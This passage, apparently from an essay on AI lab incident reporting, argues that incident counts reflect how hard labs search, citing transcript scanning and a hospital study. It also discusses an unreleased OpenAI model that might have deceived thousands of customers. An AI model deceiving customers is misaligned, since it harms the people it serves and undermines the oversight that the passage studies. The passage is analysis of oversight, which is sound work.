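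Labs that search harder also find more incidents. Anthropic found four by scanning 481 million transcripts, while a rival that scanned no transcripts could truthfully report no known incidents. Edmondson's hospital study had the same problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no row in the table, which may mean that they had fewer incidents, looked less carefully or said less about what they found.

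No one knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. The model might have deceived thousands of customers, or OpenAI's existing safeguards might have caught nearly everything.

Calculating a rate would require a record of every time staff at a company raised a serious safety concern about a release or a test, including the concerns managers rejected, and of what happened next. OpenAI's new procedure for flagging incidents could produce part of such a record, since every flagged case has to go on one of three tracks. But OpenAI has no plan to publish the cases in which an employee wanted to publish and senior leaders refused, which would be the most informative.
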